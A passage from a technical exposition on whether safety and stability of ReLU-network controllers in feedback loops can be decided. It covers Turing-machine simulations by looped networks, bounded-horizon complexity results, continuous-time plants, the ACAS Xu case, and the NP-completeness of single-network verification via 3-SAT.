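The finite list of commands in the model of Clavière and colleagues is another obstacle. A copying plant with five possible commands has at most five possible states after the first step, so safety is easy to decide. But safety becomes hard to decide again if the plant adds the command to its state, x⁺ = x + u. Each line of a two-counter program changes (p, c₀, c₁) in only one or two ways, for example by (1, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 0), so a finite list of commands is enough to run the program.

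If the network always outputs the same command, a piecewise-linear plant (one made of finitely many affine pieces) can run the program instead. But at least one of the two has to be nonlinear. If both are linear, the loop repeats a linear map, and it is not known whether some reachability questions for such maps, such as the Skolem problem, are decidable.

### Korda's theorem on linear plants

The network can make stability undecidable too. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, studies loops of the form

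x⁺ = Ax + Bψ(x),

where A and B describe a linear plant and ψ is a ReLU network. Korda proves that no algorithm can decide, for all rational matrices and weights, whether such a loop is globally asymptotically stable, that is, stable at 0 and drawn back to it from every starting state.

The proof takes only a few lines because it uses an older theorem about saturation. The function sat(z) leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged, replacing larger numbers with 1 and smaller ones with −1. In *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable* (1999), Blondel, Bournez and colleagues proved Eduardo Sontag's conjecture that no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability for all systems x⁺ = sat(Dx), where D is a square rational matrix.

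Two ReLU units are enough to compute the saturation function:

sat(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

For z = 3 this is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, for z = 0.5 it is 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5, and for z = −2 it is 0 − 0 − 1 = −1. A network with one hidden layer can therefore compute ψ(x) = sat(Dx). Korda sets A to zero and B to the identity matrix, so the plant again copies its command.

The theorem covers linear plants as a class, but stability is easy to check for some of them. If B = 0, the controller has no influence, and stability depends only on whether all eigenvalues of A have magnitude below 1. For practical verification, the theorem implies that no computable formula can give the required size of a sum-of-squares certificate, Korda's main tool for proving stability.

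Blondel and colleagues faced a harder problem, because stability again concerns more than properly encoded starting points. They start from Hooper's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a given Turing machine halts from every possible configuration. Their result also shows that we can't compute how long to simulate a saturated system before concluding that it won't bring every starting point to 0. If a linear system with n variables brings every starting point exactly to 0, it does so within n steps. But for infinitely many n, some saturated system with n variables brings every point to 0 only after more than 2ⁿ steps, and the same is true with any other computable function in place of 2ⁿ.

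### Storing a tape in a number

In *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) showed that a network run in a loop can simulate a universal Turing machine, one that can run any other Turing machine from its description. They estimated that fewer than 100,000 units would be enough. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and cuts off values below 0 and above 1, which two ReLUs can also do. Researchers in the field had tended to think that units also needed to multiply their inputs with one another, as they did in Jordan Pollack's earlier universal network.

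They also pointed out that no algorithm can decide whether a given unit will ever output 1. The question is decidable for units that only switch between 0 and 1, because the network then has finitely many states, and they expected it to be decidable for purely linear units too. Their own units are linear in the middle and flat at both ends, and a network of such units can run any program.

Hyötyniemi adapted the idea to networks with ReLU units in 1996. Schilling and Zimmermann acknowledge this work and say the value of their own encoding is mainly pedagogical.

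The counters in their network can grow without limit, so the plant needs unbounded space. A loop that stays within a bounded region has to store its memory in the digits of fractions. However, a ReLU network can't reliably read a tape of zeros and ones stored as a binary fraction. The tapes 0111…1 and 1000…0 start with different symbols, but their binary fractions are almost equal if the tapes are long. To tell them apart, the network would have to change its output from 0 to 1 over an arbitrarily small distance, which it can't do because its fixed weights limit its slope.

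*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) solves this with base-4 fractions that use only the digits 1 and 3. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, and 3 stands for the symbol 1. A number that begins with 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and a number that begins with 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. No encoded number falls between 1/2 and 3/4, so the network can change its output gradually across that gap.

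They store each half of the tape as a stack, with the symbol nearest the machine's head on top. If q is the number for a stack, all the operations are simple:

- To read the top symbol, compute 4q − 2 and cut the result off at 0 and 1.
- To remove a top symbol b, replace q with 4q − 2b − 1.
- To add a symbol b on top, replace q with q/4 + b/2 + 1/4.

For example, a stack with 1 on top and 0 below it is encoded as 0.31 in base 4, or 13/16. Then 4q − 2 is 1.25, so the network reads a 1. Removing this symbol gives 13/4 − 3 = 1/4, which is 0.1 in base 4 and encodes a stack containing only 0. With this encoding, 1,058 units are enough for a universal network, and the simulation takes time proportional to the Turing machine's running time.

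### Starting from a region

All these simulations start from one carefully chosen point, but engineers usually want to verify a whole region of starting states. Most points in such a region don't encode any configuration, and the network may behave strangely on them.

The four-line program with DEC(0) shows the problem. It never halts, and from (0, 0, 0) the loop never reaches p = 3. But suppose that c₀ may start anywhere between 0 and 0.9. From c₀ = 0.9, the pair (p, c₀) runs through

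(0, 0.9), (1, 1.9), (2, 0.9), (2.7, 0.9), (3, 0.9).

At line 2 the zero test gives ReLU(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 instead of 0 or 1, so the network carries out a tenth of the jump. One step later the loop reaches the forbidden value, whether or not the program halts.

For undecidability alone, there is a simple repair. Let p start between −3 and −2 and let both counters start between 0 and 1. The network computes

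b = ReLU(−p) − ReLU(−p − 1),

which is 1 when p is −1 or less and 0 when p is 0 or more. It subtracts b inside the ReLU for each counter and uses ReLU(p) in place of p in the formula for p'. The first pass then sends the entire box to (0, 0, 0), and the program starts normally from there. Reachability is therefore undecidable even if the starting set is a solid box.

Erasing the start is no use if the starting region has to represent many possible inputs to a program, as in the question of whether a program accepts at least one input. Questions of this type are important for bounded horizons. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, found a construction that works for them. For any Turing machine they build a ReLU network with at most four units in each hidden layer. When the network runs in a loop, it simulates the machine exactly, and its state stays in a four-dimensional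 cube with sides from 0 to 1:

| Coordinate | Content |
|---|---|
| x₁ | the tape to the left of the head |
| x₂ | the machine's internal state, followed by the rest of the tape |
| x₃ | space for intermediate results |
| x₄ | a flag for invalid inputs |

The tape uses the digits 1 and 3 as before. Bournez and colleagues prove that adding layers cannot turn every input in a box into a valid encoding unless all the inputs become the same one. ReLU networks are continuous, and between any two valid encodings there is a gap that contains none. If two inputs led to different encodings, moving along the straight line between the inputs would move the output continuously from one encoding to the other, so some input on the line would produce an output in the gap.

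The network therefore detects invalid inputs without correcting them. In each pass it checks the first digit of each half of the tape. For a number x between 0 and 1, it computes y = 4x and the error

err(y) = ReLU(1 − y) + ReLU(½ − |y − 2½|),

where two further ReLUs can compute the absolute value. The error is 0 if y lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, which is where valid first digits put it, and positive otherwise. A similar check covers the machine's internal state. The flag x₄ then becomes the larger of its old value and the new error, so it can never go down. The target region requires x₄ = 0, which means that a trajectory with an error in it can't count as a success.

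Three values of x₁ or of the tape part of x₂ show how this works:

- 1/3 is 0.111… in base 4. Here y is 4/3, the error is 0, and the digits that follow are valid too.
- 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4. Here y is 1/2 and the error is 1/2, so the flag stays at 1/2 or more from the first pass onwards.
- 5/16 is 0.11 in base 4, followed by zeros. The first two digits are valid. The error appears only if the machine removes both of them, which brings a zero to the front.

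The last case shows why the check has to run alongside the simulation. A finite ReLU network can't recognise a completely valid tape in one pass, because the set of valid encodings has infinitely many gaps. But it only needs to check the digits that reach the front as the machine moves. Invalid digits that never reach the front don't matter, because the machine would behave the same way if they were all 1.

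In this construction, the starting region can be a box that leaves x₁ free and allows any digits in x₂ after the machine's initial state. Only x₃ and x₄ must start at exactly 0. Reaching the target from some point in the box then means the machine accepts some tape. Whether it does is undecidable without a time limit. With a time limit, the difficulty depends on how large the limit may be.

The simulation must be exact because each shift of the tape multiplies a coordinate by 4, so an error of ε grows to about 4ᵏε after k shifts. The effect of noise and rounding is therefore a separate question.

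Bournez and colleagues also note that their construction works for a universal Turing machine, which gives a single fixed network that can run any program. Safety is therefore undecidable even for this one controller if the starting point can vary.

### Finding failures and confirming safety

An algorithm can still find every failure if the plant is piecewise-linear. From a single starting point, it can run the loop until a forbidden state appears. A region contains infinitely many points, but a ReLU network turns a region with flat sides, called a polyhedron, into a finite number of polyhedra. If the plant does the same, the algorithm can compute the set of states the loop can reach after each step and stop when one of these sets overlaps the forbidden region.

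Schilling and Zimmermann use Büchi automata to prove this for a more general class of plants. A Büchi automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads an endless string of symbols and accepts the string if the machine passes through certain states infinitely often. Here, each string contains the binary digits of several real numbers side by side. Such automata can check addition, multiplication by a fixed rational number and linear inequalities. For any ReLU network, some Büchi automaton accepts exactly the pairs of an input x and its output N(x).

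If another automaton describes the plant, an algorithm can combine the two into one that describes k iterations of the control loop, then check whether any string leads from the starting set to the target. Such plants include those that switch between linear rules according to linear conditions on their state and command, such as simple models of cruise control.

Although no algorithm can confirm every safe loop, many are easy to confirm, even if they never repeat a state. Consider the program

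- 0: INC(0)
- 1: JZ(1, 0)
- 2: STOP

Counter 1 is always 0, so line 1 always jumps back to line 0 while counter 0 keeps growing. A simulation of the loop never ends or returns to an earlier state. Safety still has a short proof, which uses the set of all states where p is 0 or 1, c₁ is 0, and c₀ is any whole number. The loop starts in this set, no step leads out of it, and it contains no state with p = 2.

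A set with these three properties is an inductive invariant. For piecewise-linear loops, an algorithm can list all finite unions of polyhedra with rational coefficients and check whether each one is an inductive invariant. If every safe loop had an invariant of this form, the algorithm would eventually find it, and safety would be semi-decidable. Safety is not semi-decidable, so some safe loops have no such invariant. The same reasoning applies to any other kind of safety proof that a computer can list and check, so every sound verification method for these loops fails on some safe ones.

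With stability the asymmetry can go the other way. Blondel and colleagues show that an algorithm can confirm every stable system x⁺ = sat(Dx), although it can't recognise every unstable one. The algorithm first checks that the system would be stable without saturation. After one step, every state is in the cube with sides from −1 to 1, so the algorithm computes the image of this cube after one step, two steps and so on, and stops when an image lies strictly inside the cube. From then on no state reaches the saturation limits, so the system behaves like the stable linear one and converges to 0. Because the cube is closed and bounded, the algorithm finds such an image after a finite number of steps for every stable system.

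A cycle that avoids 0 proves that a system is unstable, and an algorithm could find any such cycle by trying longer and longer ones. If every unstable system had one, stability would be decidable. Stability is undecidable, so some unstable saturated systems have no cycle that avoids 0.

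## Does a bounded time horizon make the question decidable?

A bounded time horizon makes the question decidable for many loops. The undecidability proofs so far all need a loop that may run for an unlimited time. Clavière and colleagues call safety undecidable even over a fixed horizon, which is 20 seconds for ACAS Xu, and with a plant that satisfies a Lipschitz condition, but the theorems they cite, from Alur and colleagues and from Hainry, set no time limit. In the clock construction of Alur and colleagues, adding one to a counter takes one unit of time. That automaton therefore completes about 20 program steps in 20 units, and running the program for 20 steps is enough to determine what it does in that time.

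A time limit doesn't always help, though. The answer depends on how much the plant and the controller can do before time runs out.

### Unrolling the loop

If time moves in discrete steps and the plant's update rule is piecewise-linear, each control step is a piecewise-linear function of the state, and so is a sequence of k steps. Unrolling the loop, which means placing k copies of the network and the plant one after another, gives a single larger network that computes all k steps in one pass. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, so 20 control steps unroll to 6,000 hidden units, plus any that the plant needs.

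An algorithm can check the unrolled network by going through its activation patterns, the possible combinations of units being on or off. For any one pattern, the state after each step is an affine function of the starting state. A finite list of linear inequalities can therefore express that a starting state is allowed, produces this pattern and leads to a forbidden state, and standard methods can tell whether any starting state satisfies them all. This proves that the question is decidable, but with 6,000 units there are up to 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 1,807 digits, so nobody could run the algorithm in this form.

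Bournez and colleagues use the same inequalities to show that every failure has short evidence. If a list of linear inequalities with rational coefficients has a solution, it also has one made of reasonably short fractions. So if some starting state leads to a forbidden state within T steps, even one whose coordinates have endless digits, then so does a starting state whose number of digits grows only polynomially with T and the size of the network.

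### Three ways to state the time limit

The difficulty depends on how the problem states T. Bournez and colleagues prove the following for the question of whether a looped ReLU network can get from a starting region to a target region:

| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| T, written in unary | NP-complete |
| T, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| no limit | undecidable |

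Complexity theory compares an algorithm's running time with the length of its input, so it matters whether the time limit is written in unary or binary. The number 1,000 takes a thousand marks in unary but only ten digits in binary. With a unary limit, the input has at least as many symbols as the run has steps, so the unrolled network is only polynomially larger than the input. With a binary limit, each extra digit doubles the number of steps, so the unrolled network can be exponentially larger than the input.

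NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which the evidence may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no method can be fast on every input when the time limit is written in binary, even if P equals NP.

All three results hold for networks with at most four units per layer and for box-shaped regions. The proofs use the simulation of Turing machines from the previous section and change only the question about the machine. In the unary case, the machine receives a list of conditions on n switches and checks whether a given setting meets them all. The digits of the starting state contain the setting, so some starting state reaches the target exactly when some setting meets all the conditions.

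When T is written in binary, the machine contains a small circuit that generates the conditions one at a time. A circuit that takes 40-digit binary numbers as input can describe about a trillion conditions. The loop needs an enormous number of steps to check them all, but T still has few digits. The switch settings still fit into a single coordinate of the starting state, because an exact real number can have unlimited digits.

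Much of this difficulty comes from the search over starting states. If a Turing machine's input is fixed and the time limit T is written in binary, an algorithm can run the machine for T steps. This problem is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems that deterministic algorithms can solve in exponential time. It has no polynomial-time algorithm either, but it doesn't require a search through exponentially long inputs.

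The notation hardly matters for a horizon of 20 steps, but it does for long runs. A cruise control that makes ten decisions per second makes 360,000 of them on a ten-hour drive. That number has only 19 binary digits, but unrolling a 300-unit network over that many steps would produce 108 million units. A guarantee over a short horizon is also weaker. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) argue that a guarantee for a few seconds is often insufficient, because adaptive cruise control must be safe however long the trip is.

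### Polynomial plants

If the plant moves in steps and its update rule is a polynomial, safety over a fixed number of steps is still decidable. This follows from Alfred Tarski's theorem on quantifier elimination. Quantifier elimination means replacing a statement that contains "there is an x" or "for all x" with an equivalent one that doesn't mention x. For example, "there is a real number x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0. Tarski found an algorithm that does this for every statement about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities.

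ReLU units fit into this framework, because y = max(0, z) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

Take the plant x⁺ = x² + u with the controller u = −ReLU(x), and let x₀ be between 0 and 1. The first step gives x₁ = x₀² − x₀, which is between −1/4 and 0. The ReLU then outputs 0, so x₂ = (x₀² − x₀)². To find how large x₂ can be, we eliminate x₀ from the statement "there is an x₀ between 0 and 1 with (x₀² − x₀)² ≥ c", which leaves c ≤ 1/16. If the forbidden states are those with x ≥ 0.1, the loop therefore can't be in one after two steps.

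The computation required grows quickly with the number of steps. A plant that squares its state doubles the degree of the polynomial at every step, so after 20 steps the degree can be 1,048,576. Giving each intermediate state its own variable keeps the degree low but leaves far more variables to eliminate, and general elimination algorithms can take doubly exponential time in the number of variables. Reachability formulas use only "there is" quantifiers, which allows faster algorithms, but the known ones still take exponential time in the worst case.

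Short evidence is no longer guaranteed either. The only dangerous starting state might be √2, which can't be written as a fraction. Even when every number is whole, squaring 2 twenty times in a row gives a number with about 316,000 digits. Bournez and colleagues report a related theorem by Adrian Wurm that exactly checking a single pass through a network whose units compute a nonlinear polynomial is complete for ∃R. This is the class of problems that can be efficiently reduced to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and is probably larger. The same question can arise from a single step of a polynomial plant, because the plant can move from a given region to the point 0 exactly when a system of polynomial equations has a solution in that region.

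Decidability also depends on the network's units. Teuber and colleagues list safety verification as decidable for networks built from polynomial pieces, which include ReLU networks, but not for those with sigmoid units. A sigmoid unit computes 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and Tarski's algorithm doesn't cover the exponential function.

### Continuous time and exact contact

Most physical plants move continuously, so the Lipschitz condition limits how fast errors can grow. If L is its bound on the slope of f, two trajectories that start a distance d apart and receive the same commands are at most d·exp(Lt) apart after time t. With L = 1 per second and a horizon of 20 seconds, errors grow by a factor of at most about 485 million, so nine extra digits of precision are enough to compensate. An algorithm can therefore compute the trajectory to any desired precision if it can compute f.

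The computation may be slow, however. Kawamura (2010), in *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete*, answers a question Ko asked in 1983 by showing that computing the solution between times 0 and 1 can be PSPACE-complete, even if a computer can evaluate the Lipschitz function f in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. Kawamura explains that the Lipschitz condition makes the feedback in the differential equation weak, but still strong enough to carry out any computation in PSPACE.

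A long horizon can have the same effect in a simpler plant. In *One Polynomial Field for Every Euler Step and the Flow*, Bournez (2026) constructs a single polynomial system whose state stays in a bounded box. Predicting its output is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is written in binary, even though small disturbances don't change the answer. This holds whether the system moves continuously or in steps.

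Extra precision can't settle every safety question. Suppose two aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart. A sufficiently precise computation proves the loop unsafe if their closest approach is 490 feet and safe if it is 510 feet. If the closest approach is exactly 500 feet, more precision narrows the range of possible distances around 500 feet but never rules out a distance slightly below it. A tie between two of the network's scores causes the same difficulty, because the next command depends on which score is lower.

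This difficulty already exists for linear plants. Suppose a weight on a frictionless spring starts one metre to the right of its resting point, swings to exactly one metre on the left, and turns back. Simple algebra shows whether it touches a wall one metre to the left, but a linear plant with several oscillations at unrelated frequencies can come close to a surface in much more complicated ways. Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell (2015), in *On the Skolem Problem for Continuous Linear Dynamical Systems*, study whether a linear plant's trajectory reaches a given hyperplane within a bounded time. Whether this question is decidable was open, and they prove that it is if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, the conjecture rules out all algebraic coincidences between exponentials except those that follow from rules such as exp(a + b) = exp(a)·exp(b). *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*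 (2026) describes it as still widely open.

*On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* traces the difficulty to trajectories that touch the hyperplane without crossing it. Without such trajectories, the bounded question is easy to decide. A proof that the bounded question is undecidable would disprove Schanuel's conjecture, so undecidability seems unlikely. Chonev and colleagues also show that the unbounded question reduces to the bounded one if all the plant's frequencies are rational multiples of one another.

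### Lipschitz plants with an undecidable bounded question

For some classes of Lipschitz plants, safety over one second is undecidable. One such class allows f to be any function that a program can compute to any precision. For a given program, let c be 2⁻ⁿ if the program halts after n steps and 0 if it never halts. Running the program for n steps is enough to compute c to within 2⁻ⁿ, so c is a computable number even if nobody knows whether it is zero. If the plant x' = c starts at 0 and all positive states are forbidden, it enters the forbidden region within one second if and only if the program halts.

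This plant moves at a constant rate, so nonlinearity has nothing to do with the result. The example may also look like a trick, because it hides the halting problem inside a coefficient. But undecidability can also arise when f has an explicit formula. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a polynomial equation p(a₁, …, aₖ) = 0 has a solution in whole numbers. Let a₁ to aₖ be coordinates of the plant that never change, and let another coordinate y start at 0 and follow

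y' = [p(a)² + sin²(πa₁) + … + sin²(πaₖ)] / (1 + |a|²)ᵐ.

The numerator is zero only if all the aᵢ are whole numbers and solve the equation. The plant is Lipschitz for large enough m. If the aᵢ may start anywhere, some starting state leads to y = 0 after one second if and only if the equation has a solution. An algorithm that decides safety would therefore solve Matiyasevich's problem when the forbidden condition is y = 0 at time 1.

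This argument requires an unbounded starting region, and both arguments depend on whether a number is exactly zero. Neither covers a plant with an explicit polynomial formula that starts in a bounded region and stays in one. No algorithm is known for that class, since it includes linear plants for which the question is open, and there seems to be no undecidability proof either.

Bournez and colleagues list a related open problem about neural differential equations, in which a network computes the rate of change. Their NP, NEXP and undecidability results also hold for these equations if a computer solves them in fixed steps. But they don't know whether the continuous motion of a Lipschitz, piecewise-linear plant can simulate every Turing machine, even with unlimited time.

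### An endless run in under two seconds

Without the Lipschitz condition, a plant can fit an endless computation into a finite time. Take any plant y' = f(y) and add a coordinate z that starts at 0:

y' = (1 + z²)·f(y)

z' = 1 + z².

Then z = tan t, so at time t the new plant is in the state the old one reaches at time tan t. As t approaches π/2, or about 1.5708 seconds, tan t grows without limit. If the old plant carries out one program step per second, the new one has finished 1,000 steps by 1.5698 seconds and a million steps by 1.570795 seconds.

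Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2018) describe this kind of speed-up in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations*. Because it makes elapsed time a poor measure of how much a plant has computed, they use the length of the plant's trajectory, which doesn't change when the plant follows the same path faster.

The polynomial plants that Graça and colleagues built to simulate Turing machines remain polynomial after the speed-up. Every program that halts now does so in less than π/2 seconds, so safety over two seconds is undecidable for polynomial plants in general. If the program doesn't halt, the trajectory still ends at π/2, where z becomes infinite. The state of a Lipschitz plant can't become infinite in finite time, because of the exponential bound.

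It can even be undecidable whether the trajectory lasts until the horizon. Graça, Buescu and Campagnolo proved this for polynomial plants, according to *Computational complexity of solving polynomial differential equations over unbounded domains with non-rational coefficients* (2016). In *A simple geometric construction of an ODE with undecidable blow-ups*, Huynh (2024) builds a smooth plant whose state becomes infinite in finite time exactly when a universal Turing machine halts. Terence Tao had speculated in 2017 that one might program a differential equation to do this.

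Polynomial plants can be difficult to follow even if their trajectories never end. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ all start at 1, with

x₁' = x₁, x₂' = x₁x₂, x₃' = x₁x₂x₃.

After two seconds x₃ has 259 digits, and after three seconds it has about 84 million. *Computational complexity of solving polynomial differential equations over unbounded domains* (2014) uses such a tower of exponentials as a warning. On any fixed time interval, an algorithm can compute the solution in time polynomial in the number of digits of precision, but this bound does not account for the length of the interval.

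This behaviour may not matter for a real machine. *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations* (2020) points out that a trajectory may become infinite only from starting states irrelevant to the model, or only long after it has reached its target. If an engineer can show that a polynomial plant stays in a bounded region until the horizon, the slope of f is bounded there, so the plant behaves like a Lipschitz one.

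### Unlimited switching

Hybrid automata can also fit infinitely many program steps into a finite time. Their jumps take no time, so an automaton might carry out one step in half a second, the next in a quarter of a second, and so on. It would then finish all the steps within one second, even though every variable changes at a moderate rate.

In *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time*, Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues (2011) study rectangular automata, in which each variable's rate stays between fixed bounds in each mode and jump conditions compare variables only with constants. They show that reachability within a time limit is decidable if no rate is ever negative. This class includes automata with stopwatches, for which Henzinger and colleagues had proved the unbounded question undecidable, so here the time limit makes the question decidable. But if rates may be positive or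 negative, or if the automaton may compare two variables, reachability is undecidable even with a time limit. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) proves that the decidable case is NEXP-complete, like the problem for looped networks with a binary limit.

Limiting the number of jumps helps further. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) limits both time and jumps, and states that earlier work had shown this bounded problem to be undecidable for simple hybrid automata. That result can't hold for the constant-rate automata of Alur and colleagues if their regions and jump conditions are linear, because each possible sequence of k jumps then gives a finite list of linear inequalities, as each activation pattern does for an unrolled network.

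### Correcting the claim about ACAS Xu

Neither kind of acceleration can occur in the ACAS Xu loop, because its plant is Lipschitz and its controller changes the command at most once per second. Within 20 seconds the controller can issue a new command only 19 times, which allows 5¹⁹, or about 19 trillion, sequences.

For each sequence, the lines and arcs that the two aircraft follow have explicit formulas made of polynomials, sines and cosines. The same functions can define the network's inputs, which are distances, speeds and angles, and the angles stay within a bounded range. The whole safety question therefore becomes one statement about real numbers. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed that, if Schanuel's conjecture is true, an algorithm can decide every statement built from polynomials, exponentials, and sines and cosines on a bounded interval. So if the conjecture is true, exact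 safety over 20 seconds is decidable for ACAS Xu and for all loops of the same form with other rational weights, speeds and distances. The algorithm would be too slow to be practical, which justifies computing an over-approximation instead, as Clavière and colleagues do. An over-approximation is a set that contains all the reachable states and possibly others.

Their claim that safety over a fixed horizon is undecidable for nonlinear plants, whatever the controller, is too broad. No algorithm decides safety over a fixed horizon for all Lipschitz plants if f may be any computable function, but this is true even for plants that move at a constant rate. The bounded question is decidable for some classes of nonlinear plants, such as polynomial plants that move in discrete time steps, and may be open for others.

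## How hard is it to check a pre-condition and post-condition on one ReLU network?

Finding an input that breaks the post-condition is NP-complete, and proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete. Both results concern one pass through the network, but they also matter for loops with a piecewise-linear plant, because unrolling turns a fixed number of control steps into one pass through a larger network.

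### The question as linear inequalities

An instance consists of a ReLU network with rational weights and biases, a list of linear inequalities that describes the allowed inputs, and another list that describes a target region for the outputs. The question is whether the network maps some allowed input into the target region. To check a post-condition, an engineer defines the target region as the outputs that violate it.

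Let y₁ to y₅ be the scores of an ACAS Xu network, where the lowest one wins and y₁ stands for "clear of conflict". If the network must never give that advice when the intruder is close and on a collision course, the target is

y₁ ≤ y₂, y₁ ≤ y₃, y₁ ≤ y₄, y₁ ≤ y₅.

Another property is that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away. This fails if any of the other four scores is below y₁, so verifying it takes four checks, one for each score. Splitting a property this way multiplies the work by a small number and does not change the theoretical result.

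### Why a violation has short evidence

Membership in NP requires short evidence for every "yes". *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* uses the activation pattern, which takes one bit per hidden unit. A fixed pattern turns every ReLU into linear conditions. For a unit that receives z and outputs y, they are

- on: z ≥ 0 and y = z
- off: z ≤ 0 and y = 0.

The weighted sums, the pre-condition and the target are already linear, so fixing each ReLU as on or off leaves a linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities that algorithms can solve in polynomial time. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, so 300 bits, one for each unit's state, are enough evidence for any violation.

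The tiny network from the first section shows how this works. It computes

−0.5·ReLU(−x₁ + 4x₂ + 5) + ReLU(3x₁ − 8x₂ + 6) + 2.

Let x₁ again lie between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and let the post-condition be that the output is at most −2. Each pattern gives its own linear program:

| First unit | Second unit | Output | Largest output in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 3.5x₁ − 10x₂ + 5.5 | −1, at (1, 1) |
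| on | off | 0.5x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 | about −2.17, at (2/3, 1) |
| off | on or off | – | no input in the box has this pattern |

The pattern with both units on is evidence of a violation, since −1 is greater than −2. The pattern with only the first unit on contains no violation, but that doesn't rule out a violation in another pattern. If a violation exists, one correctly guessed pattern is enough to show it, but showing that none exists seems to require checking every pattern.

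Katz and colleagues had given a more direct argument, in which the evidence is the violating input itself and the check is to run the network on it. This check is fast only if the input is short. Evidence for a problem in NP must have a length at most polynomial in the size of the instance, but the inputs here are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that the original proof contains no such bound on the input's length.

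The gap matters because the same argument would also apply to a network whose units square their inputs, where the only violating input might be √2, as with polynomial plants. The proof therefore needs a property specific to ReLU networks that rules this out.

Guessing the pattern instead of the input avoids the problem, because a pattern has a fixed length. In the extended version of their paper, Sälzer and Lange also show that a violating input works as evidence after all. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution in short fractions, which is also why looped networks have short evidence. Such a solution comes from turning some of the inequalities into equations and solving them. Cramer's rule then gives each coordinate as a ratio of two determinants, and the number of digits in a determinant grows only polynomially. So whenever there is a violation, there is a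 short violating input, and the claim by Katz and colleagues was right even though their proof was incomplete.

The pattern argument also works for other piecewise-linear units, with the evidence recording which piece each unit is on. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, because if that number stays below a fixed bound, an algorithm can try all the patterns in polynomial time.

### From switches to ReLUs

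The proof of NP-hardness translates 3-SAT into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether on/off switches can be set to meet every condition in a list. Each condition, called a clause, has three literals. A literal is either a switch, which is true when on, or the negation of a switch, which is true when the switch is off. A clause holds if at least one of its literals is true.

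Katz and colleagues represent each switch by one input of the network, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The negation of x is then 1 − x. If s is the sum of a clause's three literals, the network computes the clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − s).

This is 0 if s = 0 and 1 if s is 1, 2 or 3. The ReLU ensures that a clause with three true literals counts the same as a clause with one. The network adds up the values of all m clauses, and the target total is m.

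Take a formula with two clauses:

- A: x₁ is on, or x₂ is on, or x₃ is on
- B: x₁ is off, or x₂ is off, or x₃ is on.

The network computes A as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃). The literals in B sum to (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) + x₃, so its formula simplifies to 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1). When x₁ is 1 and the others are 0, A and B are both 1 and the total is 2, as it should be. When x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₃ is 0, B is 0.

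This would complete the proof if the inputs could only be 0 or 1, but a pre-condition can't enforce that. A region described by linear inequalities contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so if it contains 0 and 1, it also contains ½. At (½, ½, ½), every literal equals ½, negated or not, so every clause has s = 1.5 and counts as true.

This doesn't change the result for the formula above, which has a proper solution anyway. But the formula made of all eight possible clauses on three switches, one for each choice of which switches to negate, has no solution, because every setting breaks exactly one clause. The point (½, ½, ½) still gives all eight clauses the value 1, so the network reaches its target. The same happens with every other 3-SAT formula, so the answer would always be "yes", whether or not the formula has a solution.

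### Forcing the inputs to be 0 or 1

The repair by Sälzer and Lange adds one more expression for each switch:

b(x) = ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½.

The two ReLUs together give the distance between x and ½. On the interval from 0 to 1, that distance is ½ only at the two ends, so b(x) = 0 only if x is 0 or 1. In between, b(x) is negative, for example −0.1 at x = 0.9 and −0.5 at x = ½. The target now requires the clauses to total m and every b to equal 0.

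| (x₁, x₂, x₃) | A | B | A + B | b(x₁), b(x₂), b(x₃) | In the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | yes |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | no |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | no |
| (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | −0.1, 0, 0 | no |
| (½, ½, ½) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −½, −½, −½ | no |

Only b excludes the point in the last row. With b in place, an input is in the target exactly when it is a setting of the switches that makes all the clauses hold. A fast algorithm for checking networks would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and so for every problem in NP.

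Katz and colleagues had seen that they needed something of this kind. For a small number ε they compute

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

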